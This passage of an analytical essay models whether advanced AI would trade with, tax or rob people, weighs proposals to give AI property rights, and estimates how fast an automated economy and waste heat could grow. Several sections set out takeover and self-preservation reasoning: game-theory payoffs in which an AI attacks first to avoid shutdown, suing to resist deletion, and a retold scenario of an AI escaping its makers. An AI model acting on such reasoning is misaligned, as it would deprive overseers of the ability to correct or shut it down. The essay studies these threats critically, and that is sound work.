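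Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't flee, and the AI is short-sighted. The altered example suggests that short-sightedness isn't necessary, because a far-sighted AI would also get rid of people if their output was worth less to it than the resources they occupied.

In a footnote, Thompson uses comparative advantage to defend the value of human output. An AI might be better than people at producing zinc, but its computing power could be worth far more in designing nanomachines or solving interstellar engineering problems. This is a sensible point, and it changes the calculation. If running machines on the land would use computing power worth 30 elsewhere, their net yield is 30, and the AI taxes people if its discount factor is at least 0.86. If that computing power is worth only 10, the net yield is 50, and people are again worth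 less to the AI than the land. In this example, comparative advantage protects people only if the computing power needed to replace them is worth more than 20.

Whether an AI would trade with people or rob them therefore depends more on which resource it lacks than on how capable it is. Salib and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion by considering an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might escape an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips could become the scarce input again.

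Thompson also warns against giving AI systems short-term preferences. Some researchers propose this as a safety measure because an AI that cares little about the future has less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. In the original example, however, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 robs people when a more patient one would tax them. The warning is convincing for a short-sighted AI that already has enough power over people to rob them. But gaining that much power usually takes long preparation, which such an AI would avoid, so it would be most dangerous if people had given it the power themselves.

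### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in people's future output. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves very little to take, so an AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it before people produce it.

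Suppose that buying zinc is worth 50 to the AI, going elsewhere is worth 30, and raiding a poor village is worth 5. The AI must pay before it receives the zinc, so it discounts the 50. It buys the zinc if its discount factor for that delay is at least 30/50, or 0.6. Otherwise it goes elsewhere and ignores people, who remain poor but alive.

This is a clever way for weak people to bargain with a strong thief, but it works only if the thief wants goods that don't exist yet. People can refuse to mine zinc, for example, but they can't withhold the land under their village in the same way. The model also allows the AI only to trade, steal or walk away, whereas a stronger party could threaten people until they worked, as human conquerors often have.

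Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting their air. People could pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But it is hard to see what they would pay with, since a self-sufficient AI has no use for their work and could take any property it wanted.

### Giving AI systems property

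Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, propose changing the incentives by giving capable AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue over damage, as corporations can. They argue that this would make humans safer, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

At present, an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to retrain it or switch it off, and the state will back the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Threatening it with punishment adds little, because it already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with invented payoffs, in which an "attack" by people includes switching the AI off:

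| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

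A right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably prevent conflict. Suppose people keep using the AI for their own purposes but treat it somewhat better. The AI would rather fight unless it gets more than 1,000, and people would rather leave it alone unless they keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. There is enough to satisfy both if a one-sided victory is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

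Trade increases total wealth instead of dividing what already exists. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court could enforce a deal of that size, but it could not enforce a promise never to start a war. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But with a discount factor of 0.999 per exchange, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 today, which is less than the gain from attacking. For trade to be worth more, the factor has to exceed 0.9994. That is demanding if there is one exchange a year but easy if there is one a day, because a daily factor of 0.9994 is equivalent to about 0.80 a year. Frequent trade is therefore much better protection than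 occasional large deals.

Even with plenty of trade, each side should attack if it is sure that the other will. The more trade is worth, the more likely an attack must seem before a side should strike first. If trade is worth 5,001, the AI should attack when it sees more than about a 0.1 per cent chance that people are about to attack, but if trade is worth 10,000, it should attack only when it puts that chance above 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights for AIs would help by signalling that people intend to keep the peace.

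They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. None of these traders could replace their partners with machines, so the evidence applies mainly to the period when AI still needs people.

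People would also get worse peace terms as AI became stronger. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer a peace that gives each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, it can expect 76 per cent from war. Both sides could still gain from peace, but people would keep at most 24 per cent of the resources, and perhaps as little as 4. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could win at almost no cost and had nothing to gain from trade.

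Yoshua Bengio objects to AI rights altogether. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes an interview in which he says that AI models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments and that rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". The article replies that human rights law already balances competing rights. Bengio's objection still applies to Salib and Goldstein's plan, even though they don't propose an absolute right to stay switched on. They want AI systems to be able to sue over deliberate destruction, because otherwise owners could threaten to delete an AI to get better terms. A company that had to defend a shutdown in court might hesitate when it needed to act quickly.

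Property could also help an AI become dangerous. The AI could earn money honestly, spend it on weapons or better hardware, and attack when it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on not building up its capacity to harm people. They argue that an AI with wealth has something to lose, so fines would deter it. This is plausible if people can see what the AI buys and are still strong enough to confiscate its wealth. They also argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting rights could at worst delay the conflict. That conclusion depends on the payoffs they chose, and it would be wrong for an AI that people could have contained for years without granting it rights.

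Smith's case for high wages assumes that people own the AI systems and receive the profits, and one of Smith's worries is that AI could gain ownership of its own means of production. Salib and Goldstein would deliberately give AI systems that ownership. AI systems that saved much more than people did could then become richer than human owners without breaking a contract.

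## How fast an automated economy could grow

Even an AI that gave people no weight would have a reason to keep some of them alive while it depended on them. People run the power stations and factories that supply computers with electricity and spare parts. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years, so an AI that lost its human suppliers would gradually lose its hardware. How soon it could do without people depends on how fast machines can take over mines, power stations and chip factories, and then build more of these facilities. That speed also determines how long people have to notice the change and respond.

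### When AI could manage without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra, of the AI research organisation METR, defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could maintain its machines and go on multiplying after every human had died. She thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

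Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about robot hardware. Lee points to delivery robots that worked well on pavements six years ago but still aren't common. A prototype may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its cuts. Cotra thinks poor control limits today's humanoid robots more than poor hardware does, in which case better AI would make existing designs useful.

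Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

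Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to track how that number falls. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest, and those people would have to be in the right places, such as a particular mine in Chile. The number of people AI systems still need could matter more for human welfare than the date they become fully self-sufficient, because an AI that needed ten million technicians would have to feed them but would not have the same reason to feed the other eight billion people.

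### Why people could hold growth back

Growiec and Prettner use a production function, a formula for what an economy can make from its resources, to work out when machines could multiply quickly. It combines hardware, which does physical work, with software, which in their model includes all the thinking that guides the work, whether people or computers do it. If computers can do all of the thinking, output is:

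*Y* = *F*(*αK*, *A*(*hN* + *ψχK*))

Here *K* is again the stock of machines and computers, *α* is how productive the hardware is, and *A* is the level of technology. People contribute *hN*, their average skill times their number. Computers contribute *ψχK*, their computing power times the efficiency of their programs. Under *F*, production requires both hardware and software, so plenty of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

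Building more machines and computers raises both parts of this formula, because *K* appears in each. If some of the thinking still requires people, the formula becomes:

*Y* = *F*(*αK*, *γAhN*)

The constant *γ* scales people's contribution. Now *K* appears only in the hardware part, so extra machines soon have too few people to guide them.

As an extreme example, suppose every machine needs one person to direct it. An economy with 100 people and 100 machines gains nothing from another 100 machines, which stand idle. If each new machine comes with a computer that can direct it, 200 machines make twice as much as 100, and 400 make four times as much.

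Growiec and Prettner expect growth in a fully automated economy to rise towards the historical pace of computing hardware, 20 to 30 per cent a year. Output would then double about every three years. Without an AI takeover, they put growth at 1.75 per cent a year, which would double output every 40 years. The faster rate assumes that energy won't run short, though they acknowledge that power grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation might slow growth.

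They also count managerial, political and military decisions among the tasks that limit output if people keep doing them, and conclude that very fast growth requires AI to take over those decisions. That conclusion seems too strong. A parliament doesn't need twice as many members when the economy doubles, and a law that limits pollution applies to a thousand factories as easily as to ten. People could slow growth by insisting on approving every contract, but they could keep control of the main rules while slowing it much less.

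Economists disagree about how much a few remaining human tasks would matter. Jones and Tonetti model output as limited by its weakest links, so rapid progress on automated tasks raises output little until machines take over more of the remaining tasks. They estimate that machines have taken over about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. In their baseline, growth eventually explodes, but output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 and 19 per cent higher in 2060.

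Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research alone might not be enough to do this. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that a workforce that can grow with investment could bring back increasing returns to scale, in which doubling every input more than doubles output. These results are compatible with the weak-link model, because Trammell and Korinek ask what would follow from full automation, while Jones and Tonetti's slow path depends on how long full automation takes.

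Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the last few tasks that still needed people would do little to limit growth at first. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers, because everyone who lost another job could move to the remaining task. The calculation works for a task that most adults could learn quickly, like unloading lorries, but much less well for repairing chip-making machines, where retraining former accountants could take years.

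### An economy that doubles every year

Suppose an automated economy has machines and buildings worth 100 that yield 70 a year after repairs. If the economy turns all of that yield into more machines and buildings, which start producing as soon as they are ready, its capital doubles in ln 2/0.7, or about 0.99 years. If people consume half the yield, doubling takes about two years. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

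*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's series of articles, estimates the yield from American government statistics. Input–output tables record what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others, including the steel used to make machine tools and the electricity used to make the steel. Other tables show what equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. Binder uses both to find the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could expand together if none of their output went to consumers. If labour were free and factories ran as they do now, that rate would be 61 per cent a year, which doubles output in 1.1 years.

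Binder then removes some of the simplifications one by one. The table shows the resulting doubling times in months. "Round the clock" still allows for maintenance and cooling, while "non-stop" means no factory ever pauses.

| Assumptions, added in turn | As now | Round the clock | Non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become dearer | 16 | 12 | 7 |
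| Building and delivery take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots make little difference in these figures because Binder expects them to be cheap. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and chips both cost ten times as much, the round-the-clock doubling time in the series rises from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but that is a significant slowdown, although Binder's essay says that a tenfold increase in these costs wouldn't significantly affect growth.

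Oil would run short before most minerals. According to the series, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the round-the-clock doubling time to about 18 months, not counting construction delays. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage can't make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed, so the 18-month figure is probably optimistic.

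The fastest-growing economy in the model would produce very little that people want. Construction rises from about 5 per cent of output to 20 per cent, and machinery from 1 per cent to 17. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Someone replied that factories could keep building factories even if nobody wanted consumer goods, and that an arms race could absorb any amount of output. This is a fair answer about what is physically possible, but if people owned the machines and wanted to enjoy the proceeds, the last row of the table would be a better guide than the others.

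Binder considers the estimate conservative because it holds technology at its 2017 level, apart from the AI and robots that replace workers. But that exception covers everything Lee doubts, including cheap robots that seldom break and can repair each other. The tables are good evidence that existing factories could reproduce themselves quickly if labour stopped being scarce, but they aren't evidence that labour will stop being scarce.

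### Getting started

Today's economy has far fewer machine tools and building sites than one designed to grow as fast as possible, and it has almost no robots able to replace workers. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition to such a fast-growing economy with a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of the ordinary economy's output.

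In a simplified version, let *g* be the automated sector's growth rate and *s* the share of ordinary output that investors put into it each year. If the ordinary economy stays the same size, the automated sector matches it, and so doubles total output, after:

*t* = ln(1 + 1/*s*)/*g*

When *g* is 0.7, the time is 3.4 years with a share of 10 per cent and 6.6 years with a share of 1 per cent. Investing ten times as much saves only about three years because most of the growth comes from machines that build machines. Halving the growth rate to 0.35 has a larger effect, doubling both times.

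In Binder's more detailed model, total production also takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. During those years, investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, and more people might work in factories. Someone watching wages and employment could easily conclude that automation was good for workers.

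Robot makers are starting from a low base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated output in 2025 and its recent growth:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
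| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend looks the most dramatic but is the least reliable, since most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière therefore ask what would happen if humanoids suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They compare this with American fighter plane production, which was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it began, as car makers converted their plants.

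Even with unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids.

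Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030 factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Each robot might do the work of about four people, since it wouldn't need sleep or weekends off. Ten million robots could replace about 40 million workers, a little over 1 per cent of the world's workforce.

This is slower than Binder's forecast of tens of millions of robots within a few years. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots. Binder assumes that machines already do this work and that investment goes to whatever is scarce. The estimates are compatible if the first few years resemble Denain and Rivière's estimate and later years are closer to Binder's.

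Chip production may be harder to expand than gear production. A commenter on Binder's series suggests that advanced chip production could slow the whole economy's growth, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital the economy would need, so it could build a larger chip industry to make up for the delays. He says he hasn't examined the industry in detail.

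His reply also depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person. The central estimate is 10^15 operations a second, but the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. Binder accepts that a requirement 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expects AI to become more efficient. Cotra says that demand from AI companies is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the leading chips, and hopes that automating its factories would help it expand. Lee suspects the bottleneck is a shortage of experts who know how to fix the machines.

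### A solar panel that repays its energy in days

Every power system also takes energy to build, which limits how fast it can multiply. Its energy payback time is the time it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to build and yields 10 MJ a day, its energy payback time is ten days. A field of 100 panels produces enough energy to build ten more each day, so it can grow by at most 10 per cent a day. With continuous growth, the shortest doubling time is ln 2 × 10 days, or about 7 days.

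Large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, mostly because their makers design them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder has designed a system that would last only one year. Its panels are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over crops, and robots would roll them out and staple them to the ground. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, would turn about 25 per cent of the sunlight into electricity. Aluminium power lines would carry the electricity, and batteries that work by rusting iron and turning the rust back into metal would store it for the night.

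The results depend heavily on how far the electricity has to travel:

| Distance and storage | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

The doubling times are longer than the payback times alone would suggest because they include the energy and time it takes to build the factories. Building an aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes as much energy as the cell uses in about 16 days. In a slowly growing economy, that energy would be spread over years of production. But if the number of cells doubles every fortnight, most are only a few weeks old and have made little metal.

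For the system with storage and a 1,000 km power line, let *g* be the fraction by which it grows each day. The panels, lines and batteries take 10.4 days to repay, and the factories add another 154*g* days. Since the fastest possible growth rate is one divided by the total payback time:

*g*(10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

The solution is *g* = 0.054, so the system grows by 5.4 per cent a day and doubles in 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, doubling would take about a month, even without those delays.

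These figures assume abundant robot labour and decades of engineering progress. Nobody yet makes the two-layer perovskite panels on a large scale. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply, though seawater contains much more iodine and another kind of panel might not need caesium.

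Even if the design worked, it wouldn't make the whole economy double in two weeks. Binder calculates that, with present technology and factories adapted for robots, completely free energy would shorten the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steelworks would then limit growth. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder finds their limits harder to estimate from physics. The design therefore gives good reason to think that energy production needn't restrict growth to yearly doublings, but it is little help in estimating how fast everything else could multiply.

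### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In an industrial explosion, automated factories build more automated factories, and physical growth accelerates. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen in three stages.

At first, AI would direct human workers, perhaps by watching them through their phones and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones would double it again. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down to 10. Some of the gains may overlap, since part of running a firm well is getting employees to work well, so the true figure could be much lower. This stage could come quickly because it requires no new robots.

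Robots would then replace the workers and start building more robots. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital they owned. If all of that output went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. They reach a similar figure by estimating how long a robot would take to earn the cost of building another. They settle on "a few years", which is more cautious than the estimate of about a year elsewhere in the note.

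Growth would speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the experience of other industries that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for its growth rate to double. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. All nine, a 512-fold increase, would take five and a quarter years instead of nine. But this requires every other part of the economy to improve at the same pace. If the cost of chip factories stopped falling, for example, there might not be enough chips to control the robots.

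In the last stage, molecule-sized machines would build almost anything, and their numbers might double in days or weeks. The evidence for this comes from animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so brains and muscles don't prevent fast reproduction. The comparison is imperfect, however, because flies eat food that other organisms have made and don't build infrastructure such as power lines.

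Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues more broadly that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how difficult particular technologies would be to build. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI systems can do, and working out how much time and equipment they would need. The only public example Epoch AI could think of was Binder's solar design. Such studies have sometimes worked. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose these successful examples with hindsight. Without a comparable study of molecular machines, forecasts that they will arrive soon after advanced AI depend mostly on the assumption that a shortage of clever workers is holding them back.

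### Wrong parts and slow boats

George Hotz, whose company comma sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, thinks such forecasts badly underestimate how hard manufacturing is. His 2026 blog post *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, published under the name geohot, attacks *AI 2040*, a successor to the scenario *AI 2027*. He singles out its ocean data centre and asks whether anyone has considered barnacles. He writes that suppliers send the wrong part, and that chips warp in the oven that solders them to a board. Shipping parts from China by boat takes three weeks, however clever the customer is. Making a chip takes three months, and people do so little of the work that replacing them wouldn't speed it up much.

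These delays are compatible with an economy that doubles every year. A chip factory can start new batches every day, so its output can grow even though each batch takes three months. But the delay slows growth, because materials sit in unfinished chips instead of helping to build something else. If the economy doubles yearly, materials tied up for three months could otherwise have grown into about 19 per cent more capital. If it doubles monthly, they could have grown eightfold. Hotz's examples are therefore a modest objection to Binder's estimate for existing technology, but a severe one to claims of doubling in weeks, unless AI can also find faster ways to make things.

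The input–output tables already account for many of the mishaps Hotz describes, because they record what real factories bought, including the steel that ended up as scrap. But those factories also had experienced people who noticed the faults and fixed them. Hotz and Binder disagree more about whether AI could do this troubleshooting as well as people than about the speed of boats.

### How much time people would have

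*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) attributes most disagreement about the danger of AI to disagreement about how fast physical technology would advance. Cotra measures that speed by how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into one calendar year, in fields such as batteries and robotics, once AI could do all the scientists' thinking. Some people expect centuries of progress within months. Those who hold what Cotra calls the slow view think AI must first automate its own factories, but they still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster, even if they think human-level AI is close.

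The shorter the doubling time, the less chance people have to respond. Suppose automated industry uses 1 per cent of the world's present electricity supply when governments begin to negotiate a limit, and they take five years to agree on one. By then, its use will have reached about 3 per cent if it doubles every three years, 6 per cent if it doubles every two years, and 32 per cent if it doubles every year. If it doubles every eight months, automated industry would need 181 per cent of the present supply.

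Binder doubts that governments could prevent such growth for long, because a country that banned the robots would fall behind. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much. But governments could gain time in the early years by restricting the sale of precision gears and advanced chips, which the factories would depend on and only a few countries make in quantity. This leverage would shrink once the automated factories could make those parts themselves.

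## When growth would use up the energy, land and cool climate people need

An economy that keeps doubling on one planet eventually competes with people for the energy, land and cool climate they need. Counting doublings is a convenient way to judge how far off that is, because the count is the same whether a doubling takes one year or 25. The count is also useful when data is poor, because an estimate of today's energy use that is wrong by a factor of two changes it by only one doubling.

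Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres, that is 0.04 watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases from human activity currently trap about 2.7 W/m², nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat barely affects the global climate today.

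### How many doublings until the heat matters

Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 W/m² and eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C, or roughly 0.8 °C per W/m². If waste heat has the same effect, 1.25 W/m² of it would warm the Earth by 1 °C. Over the whole Earth, that is about 640 TW, or 32 times today's energy use. Energy use would reach that level after doubling five times.

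| Eventual warming from waste heat | Energy use | Doublings from today (or years, at one a year) | Years, at one every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 640 TW | 5.0 | 125 |
| 6 °C | 3,800 TW | 7.6 | 190 |
| 10 °C | 6,400 TW | 8.3 | 208 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of 6 °C might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. With a rise of 10 to 12 °C, large parts of the Earth could become too hot for people and most other mammals. Energy use would have to double only about three times to take the warming from 1 °C to that level. This warming would add to that from greenhouse gases, which would cause problems much sooner if the growth ran on coal or gas.

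The figure for 10 °C is rough because the rule of 0.8 °C per W/m² fails when warming is large. A hotter surface radiates heat faster, so each extra watt warms it less. But hotter air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Both effects add warming. Balbi and Lingam leave such feedbacks out, and their formula gives only about 0.3 °C per W/m². By that formula, 10 °C of warming takes nearly ten doublings of energy use instead of eight. It would therefore arrive almost 40 years later if energy use doubles every 25 years, but only about a year and a half later if it doubles every year.

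The oceans would delay the warming, so anyone who waited for clear signs of harm would act late. If energy use doubled every year, all the heat released up to any given time would equal only about 1.4 years' worth at the rate reached by then. When energy use reached 640 TW, that heat would be enough to warm the top 70 metres of the sea by about a quarter of a degree. Two years later, the measured warming might be 1 °C, but energy use would already be high enough to warm the Earth by 4 °C eventually.

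People living near the machines would notice the warming sooner, because waste heat is concentrated where people use energy. Balbi and Lingam mention simulations for the year 2100 in which 1.2 W/m² of waste heat over the continental United States and western Europe warms those regions by about half a degree.

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy calculates that if energy use kept growing by 2.3 per cent a year, roughly its pace over the past century, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, after about 14 doublings. Murphy uses this to show that endless growth is absurd, and doesn't think the economy could plausibly grow until waste heat became a real concern. The human population is unlikely to keep growing for centuries, fossil fuels made most of the past growth possible, and growth in energy use has already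 been slowing for 50 years.

These are good reasons to expect a human economy to stop growing in time, but some of them wouldn't apply to an automated economy. Robots don't depend on birth rates, and they could run on sunlight or nuclear power. Much then depends on whether machines can multiply as fast as Binder calculates. One reader who recommended Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder thought the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

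*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues instead that such limits would prevent explosive growth. It cites the rebound effect and faster product cycles, which use up more materials. Both points are reasonable, but the conclusion is too strong. An economy could use 32 times as much energy as today's before waste heat alone warmed the Earth by 1 °C, and most people would call growth to that level in five years explosive.

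### Sunlight, deserts and farmland

The heat an economy adds depends on where its electricity comes from. A fission or fusion plant that turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity adds 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, including the heat released when someone uses the electricity. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only to the extent that they absorb light the ground would have reflected.

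Suppose a panel turns 20 per cent of the light that falls on it into electricity and reflects 10 per cent. If pale desert reflects 35 per cent, the panel absorbs an extra 25 per cent, which is 1.25 units of heat for each unit of electricity. The same panel does better on darker surfaces:

| Source of electricity | Heat added per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fission or fusion, 40% efficient | 2.5 |
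| Power beamed from space | A little over 1 |
| Solar on desert that reflects 35% | 1.25 |
| Solar on farmland that reflects 20% | 0.5 |
| Solar on open sea that reflects 7% | Slightly below 0 |

Ground solar therefore adds far less heat than nuclear power in most places, though on bright desert it adds no less heat than power beamed from space. Balbi and Lingam estimate that solar power could cause as little as 30 per cent of the heating that nuclear power causes, but they assume panels that waste none of the light they absorb.

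The Foresight Institute's *Cool energy* is more optimistic. It estimates that sunlight warms the Earth's surface with about 50,000 TW, and concludes that solar power could increase energy use more than 3,000-fold without changing the planet's energy balance. This would require covering the Earth's whole surface with perfect panels, none of them darker than what they covered, so land would run short long before energy use grew that much.

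The ground receives about 200 W/m² of sunlight, averaged over day and night, seasons and weather, so panels that convert 20 per cent of it yield 40 W/m². Generating 640 TW at that rate would take 16 million square kilometres of panels, close to the area of all the world's cropland.

| Area covered with panels | Million km² | Power | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the world's cropland | 16 | 640 TW | 5.0 |
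| As much as the world's deserts | 50 | 2,000 TW | 6.6 |
| All land | 150 | 6,000 TW | 8.2 |
| The whole Earth, sea included | 510 | 20,400 TW | 10.0 |

These area estimates are too low if solar farms leave gaps between their rows of panels, as today's do. If panels cover only half the ground, land runs out one doubling sooner. But a unit of electricity does more useful work than a unit of energy in coal or oil, so a solar economy could produce more from the same number of terawatts.

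Better solar panels wouldn't postpone the limit for long. The best laboratory cells already convert about 39 per cent of ordinary sunlight, nearly twice the figure in the table, which is enough for about one more doubling. Machines could also do more with each unit of energy, but Murphy points out that electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient and that LED lights are within a factor of three of their theoretical limit. Computer chips have more room to improve. If they became ten times as efficient, computing could double 3.3 times without using more energy, but only if its lower cost didn't lead people to do even more of it.

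Solar panels in the deserts could power an economy almost 100 times as large as today's without using any farmland, though they would be bad for the people and animals that live there. But a firm in a hurry might prefer a nearby field to a desert 1,000 kilometres away, because farmland is flat and close to roads, power lines and existing factories. In Binder's design for fast-growing solar power, long power lines roughly double the doubling time, so the fastest-growing industry would put its factories beside its panels. Most fields would be safe for six doublings if those factories went to the desert, but farmers could lose land much earlier if they stayed where industry is now. Building in the desert would also heat the Earth more than building on farmland, because panels add more heat when they cover pale sand than when they cover crops.

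Floating solar panels would spare the land and add almost no heat. Engineers have already built some on calm reservoirs, but building them on rough seas would cost much more. Large areas of panels would also shade the plankton that fish depend on.

### The overheating scenario

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell a story of human extinction in which the Earth overheats. As The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* retells it, an AI called Sable escapes its makers and builds factories for tiny machines as strong as diamond. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Small fusion generators copy themselves every hour, the oceans boil, and the planet becomes too hot for anything but machines. Yudkowsky and Soares add in the book's online supplement, on the page *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving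 humans be a negligible expense?*, that an AI could use the oceans to cool its computers, and that leaving the Earth alone would slow it down.

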